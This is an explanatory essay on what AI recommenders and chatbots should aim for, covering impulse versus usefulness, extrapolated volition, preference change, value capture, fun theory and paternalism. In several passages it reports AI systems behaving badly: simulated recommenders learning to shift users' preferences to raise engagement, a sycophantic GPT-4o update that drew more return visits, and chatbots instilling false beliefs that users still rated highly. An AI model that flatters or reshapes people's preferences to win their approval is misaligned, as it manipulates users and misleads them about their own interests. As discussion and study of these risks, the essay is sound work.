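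**Return after a break** needs no questions at all. In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Arpit Agarwal and colleagues propose that both impulse and real usefulness bring people back, but that the effect of impulse fades quickly. A simplified version gives the extra visits a day that result from watching a clip t days ago:

Ie^(−t) + Ue^(−t/30)

I is a clip's impulsive pull and U is its lasting usefulness. Suppose a clip of a celebrity quarrel has I = 1 and U = 0.1, while a guitar lesson has I = 0.2 and U = 0.3. After a day, the quarrel adds 0.46 visits a day and the lesson adds 0.36. After a week, the quarrel adds 0.08 and the lesson adds 0.24. A company that looks only at the next day will prefer the quarrel, but one that separates the two effects can learn to recommend the lesson.

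Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in their model, enough data on when people return can separate impulse from usefulness. But they tested the method only on simulated data, and it works only if impulse is the part that fades. Addiction is a clear exception, since drug users relapse months after their last dose. The method would also mistake the students who stayed on Instagram because their friends were there for satisfied users. Companies can also bring people back with notifications, and flattery seems to have the same effect. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that, in OpenAI's tests of its sycophantic GPT-4o update, people were more likely to come back daily.

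A company could combine all four measures, but someone would have to set the weights. The feed would score higher if satisfaction and return counted most, and the song would score higher if endorsement and plans did.

### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that an AI aim for **coherent extrapolated volition** rather than any of these measurements. The AI would work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It would act only where those idealised wishes agreed.

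In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred knew that, he would ask for box B, so giving him box B serves his wish better than obeying him does. Most cases are harder, and Yudkowsky named three ways in which extrapolating what a person would want could become unreliable. He called it spread when a person's idealised wishes could come out in several different ways, muddle when those wishes contradict one another, and distance when they are so far from what the person now thinks that an explanation would make little sense to them.

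The woman's wish to stop watching after ten minutes involves little distance, because she already partly has it. Predicting that she would prefer group theory to music after a century of study involves much more, and she might reasonably say that the prediction described somebody else.

Yudkowsky wanted to stop an AI's programmers, himself included, from imposing their values on everyone. He also thought that blocking something should take less agreement than doing it. But the programmers would still decide whose minds to extrapolate, how far, and what counts as agreement. Carlsmith points out that people may diverge as they reflect, and he regards the hope that they will converge as a convenient assumption that nobody has yet defended. Yudkowsky soon considered his 2004 text out of date.

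Nobody can measure an idealised wish, either, so a developer would need a model that predicted what people would say after reflection, and a way to check it. If the check was whether users accepted the system's account of their deeper wishes, the system would do well by being persuasive.

### Changing people until they approve

All of these targets depend on people's preferences, real or predicted, and an AI can change what people prefer. Recommender systems in simulations have already learned to do this to raise engagement. In a 2024 paper, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and colleagues asked what an AI should aim for when it may have shaped the preferences it serves.

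Suppose the woman rates her present life 6 out of 10. An AI could gradually turn her into someone who spends every evening on the feed. She now rates that life at 3, but after a year of it she would rate it at 9. An AI that maximises her approval at the end of the year would make the change, and one that follows her present preferences would not. This case seems to favour following her present preferences. Now suppose the AI could instead teach her to love opera, with the same ratings of 3 now and 9 after a year. Her present preferences would rule this out too, although many people would welcome such a change.

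A rule based only on those ratings must treat the feed and the opera the same way. Carroll and colleagues compared eight definitions of what an AI should aim for when preferences can change, and found that each either rewarded some kinds of unwanted influence or was too cautious. One of the cautious definitions allows a change only if every version of the person, before and after the change, would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. This definition rules out opera because her present self prefers her present life.

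People who judge the two cases differently are probably thinking about how the change happened. It matters whether she knew about it, could have stopped it and heard good reasons along the way. A system could be told to respect conditions like these, but it would have to interpret them, and a persuasive system can always find reasons that sound good.

There is some evidence that people can still approve of conversations that have changed them in harmful ways. In Sharma and colleagues' study, users who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations highly, though ratings were below average when users seemed to have acted on a distorted value judgement or done something they came to regret.

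This can happen without an AI trying to persuade anyone. C. Thi Nguyen, who wrote about striving play, calls it **value capture** when someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simple versions of them, usually numbers, and the simple versions take over. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count, or an academic who wanted to understand the world starts to think about citation rates. Nguyen compares such values to clothes bought off the rack, because an institution made them to fit many people rather than tailoring them to one person.

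An AI designed to improve people's lives could give them a weekly score for time well spent. If a finished song earned ten points, three friends who make music together might start choosing easy songs. Later they might sincerely endorse them because they had come to care about the score. A company that measured endorsement would then conclude that its score worked.

### Good rules instead of a better target

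Yudkowsky's fun theory posts instead propose helping people without steering each life towards any target. In *Free to Optimize*, he reached this idea by thinking about the law. He had assumed that courts follow precedent out of respect for the past, which seemed backward to him, but then learned that another reason is predictability. If people know how judges will decide, they can sign contracts and make plans. The law doesn't need to make the world perfect if it lets people improve their own parts of it.

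He thinks powerful help can go wrong in two ways. People may rely on it so completely that they stop using their own strength, as some children with $100 million trust funds do. Or the help may fix the outcome so exactly that their choices no longer affect it. In his example of the second, an AI aims to ensure that you make at least $1,000,000, foresees that you will earn $999,750, and gives you the other $250. You seem to have done nearly all of the work, but the AI would have given you the whole million if it had foreseen that you would do nothing.

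| | You work | You do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The AI tops you up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| The AI gives you $1,000,000 whatever you do | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

The larger gift therefore interferes less, because every dollar you earn still adds a dollar to what you have. Yudkowsky worried that this made his values depend on exactly how an AI reached its decisions. A commenter suggested the simpler test of asking whether a difference in someone's effort leads to a matching difference in the result. By that test, an app would be a bad helper if it secretly lowered its standards until the friends always finished their song by eleven, however pleased they were.

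Yudkowsky's solution was a world with better rules, which would be stable, the same for everyone and simple enough to understand. People pray to gods because gods might make exceptions. Gravity makes none, so people learn how it works and build aeroplanes. One reader replied that rules good enough for such a world might be so complicated that they amounted to a mind. Yudkowsky answered that judges are complicated too, but people can predict them by thinking in a similar way. He admitted that existing law fails his test because nobody can know all of it, and suggested that the entire law should take no more than a month to read.

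A feed like this might show friends' posts in the order they arrived and stop after the number of minutes the user had entered. It would not predict that the user was about to have a bad evening and quietly make the clips duller so that she left. Grace writes, in another context, that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. Users may likewise prefer predictable software.

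Simple rules have drawbacks. People who make videos learn to exploit any ranking rule they can understand. A rule that suits the woman who wants to stop may also fail the widower who has nobody else to talk to at night.

### Options that should be hard to reach

Yudkowsky doubts that more freedom always makes people better off. *Harmful Options* gives several reasons to question the usual argument that an extra option can't hurt because anyone can refuse it. Comparing options takes effort, and thinking about a rejected option can spoil the chosen one, so he closes the menu as soon as he has ordered dessert. His best example is a game with a corridor, always in sight, that leads past every enemy to the prize. Its presence may make the game less enjoyable even for a player who never uses it.

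Some of the psychology behind the essay is shaky. Besides the doubtful theory of willpower, Yudkowsky relied on research suggesting that more choice makes people less satisfied. In 2010, Benjamin Scheibehenne and colleagues combined 50 experiments on too much choice, covering 5,036 people, and found an average effect close to zero, though it varied a lot between experiments. The only evidence for the corridor is anecdotal, but it fits. One reader found *Skyrim* more satisfying on a hard setting, yet was tempted to turn the difficulty down after every difficult battle.

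The case is much stronger when one mistake is ruinous. *31 Laws of Fun* summarises another post, *Devil's Offers*, about a life in which perfectly realistic virtual worlds or very addictive drugs are always available. Suppose somebody has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving in on any given day. Over 50 years, their chance of giving in at least once is 84%. If they faced the choice only once a year, it would be 0.5%.

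Yudkowsky would rather make such things hard to get than ban them, and writes that "dangerous options need correspondingly difficult locks". He hopes that by the time people can build a gun, they will know what happens when they fire it. The lock also gives an impulse time to pass. A companion app could let users turn off its suggestions to go to bed, but only in the morning and starting the following night. The delay would hardly trouble someone who had thought about the change, but it would stop the widower from making it at midnight because the companion had said it would be lonely.

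### What developers say they aim for

Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026, describing the character and conduct it wants the model to have. The company says Claude should not flatter people or actively optimise for engagement or reliance. It wants people to return to Claude as they would to someone they trust, because the conversations do them good and not because they feel compelled to. Whether reliance is acceptable depends largely on whether the person would endorse it on reflection. A programmer who wants working code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but one who has asked to improve should get help with learning. Claude should give emotional support to someone who seeks it, while showing that it cares whether they have other people to turn to.

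In August 2025 OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*: "Our goal isn't to hold your attention, but to help you use it well." It said it cared less about time spent than about whether people had done what they came for, which is close to a goal stated in advance. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. In January 2026, when it announced plans for advertising, it repeated that it did not optimise for time spent. OpenAI's Model Spec, its public rules for how its models behave, forbids the models to pursue revenue for the company as a goal of their own. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section to the Spec on supporting users' ties to other people.

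Anthropic relies mostly on idealised preferences and OpenAI mostly on stated goals and return visits. They also differ over rules. Anthropic says in its constitution that clear rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but that it generally prefers good judgement because it copes better with unfamiliar cases. Yudkowsky's proposal in *Free to Optimize* leans towards clear rules. OpenAI's Model Spec is closer to his proposal, since it ranks whose instructions take priority and gives many worked examples, but it also leaves a great deal to the model's judgement.

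Statements like these have to compete with commercial pressure. The New York Times reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that a safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can pursue that target by making its product more useful, but the target measures return visits, and the flattering update had done well on those too.

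Outside tests have found uneven compliance. HumanAgencyBench, published by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues in 2025, uses simulated requests to score chatbots on six kinds of support for users' control over their own lives, such as encouraging people to learn and leaving important decisions to them. Overall support was low to moderate. Anthropic's models scored highest on average but lowest on not trying to manipulate users' values. Language models wrote the requests and graded the replies, so the scores depend partly on those models' judgement.

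In another 2025 study, Jifan Zhang and colleagues, from Anthropic and other organisations, wrote over 300,000 requests that forced 12 models to choose between two values, such as honesty and kindness. OpenAI's models broke the company's Model Spec much more often on requests where different models disagreed. Sometimes the spec's principles conflicted, and sometimes it was too vague to settle which response was right. These tests check what a model writes in one exchange or a few. To learn whether people, on reflection, endorse their use of a chatbot, researchers would have to ask them over months and compare them with people who had used something else.

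### The charge of paternalism

Every alternative to giving people what they choose raises the question of who is entitled to decide for them. Phil Goetz, a reader of *Harmful Options*, found the discussion creepy coming from somebody who thought he knew what was good for people and planned to build an AI that would run the world. Robin Hanson asked who you would trust to remove your choices, and whether they would be justified in doing so even if you didn't trust them. One respondent conceded that adults are very rarely justified in removing the choices of other adults who haven't chosen to trust them, but made an exception for parents and children, because parents know far more and usually have the child's interests at heart.

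A powerful AI might know more than its users by a wider margin than a parent knows more than a child, but that doesn't determine whose interests the AI serves. *How Often Does Taking Away Options Help?* examines small games in which each player makes a single choice. Taking an option away from a player improves that player's own result less than a third of the time, but improves the other player's result half the time. The games don't model poor self-control, so they can't show how often a tired person would benefit from having fewer options. The results are still a reason to ask what a company gains when it removes its users' options for their own good.

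One answer to the charge is that a feed can't be neutral, because somebody has to decide what it shows first and whether the next video starts by itself. If autoplay is on when people install the app, the company has already influenced how long they watch, and turning it off by default is no more of an imposition. This justifies changing the default settings, which anyone can change back, but not removing the settings.

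People can also set limits for themselves. Most people who could set time limits in the American experiment did so, and a system that enforces such a limit is carrying out the user's own decision. Philosophers often distinguish helping people achieve their own ends from choosing ends for them, and enforcing a limit the user chose is help with her own ends. It becomes harder to defend when she changes her mind. She may want another hour at midnight because, for example, she has since learned that tomorrow's meeting is cancelled. A delay or an extra step handles this better than a refusal, because it filters out passing impulses but still allows considered changes.

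Idealised preferences are the aim most open to the charge of paternalism. If an AI acts on what it predicts a person would want after reflection, she can't prove it wrong by disagreeing, because reflection might change her mind. It is safer for the AI to offer its prediction as advice. For example, it could tell her that she has usually regretted watching videos after 11 p.m., then let her decide.

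Anthropic acknowledges the tension in its constitution, which warns against flattery and unhealthy dependence but also counts paternalism and moralising as disrespectful. A chatbot that answered every question about wine with a warning about alcohol would serve nobody's long-term interests, and most people would stop reading the warnings.

The replies cover people who want help with their own aims, or who haven't thought about their aims. Suppose the woman tries a month on the feed with breaks and a limit, then a month with neither. She prefers the second month, knowing what she remembers of each evening and how often she saw her friends. The company can reasonably ask whether the feed has shaped that preference, but it could ask the same about her liking for music.
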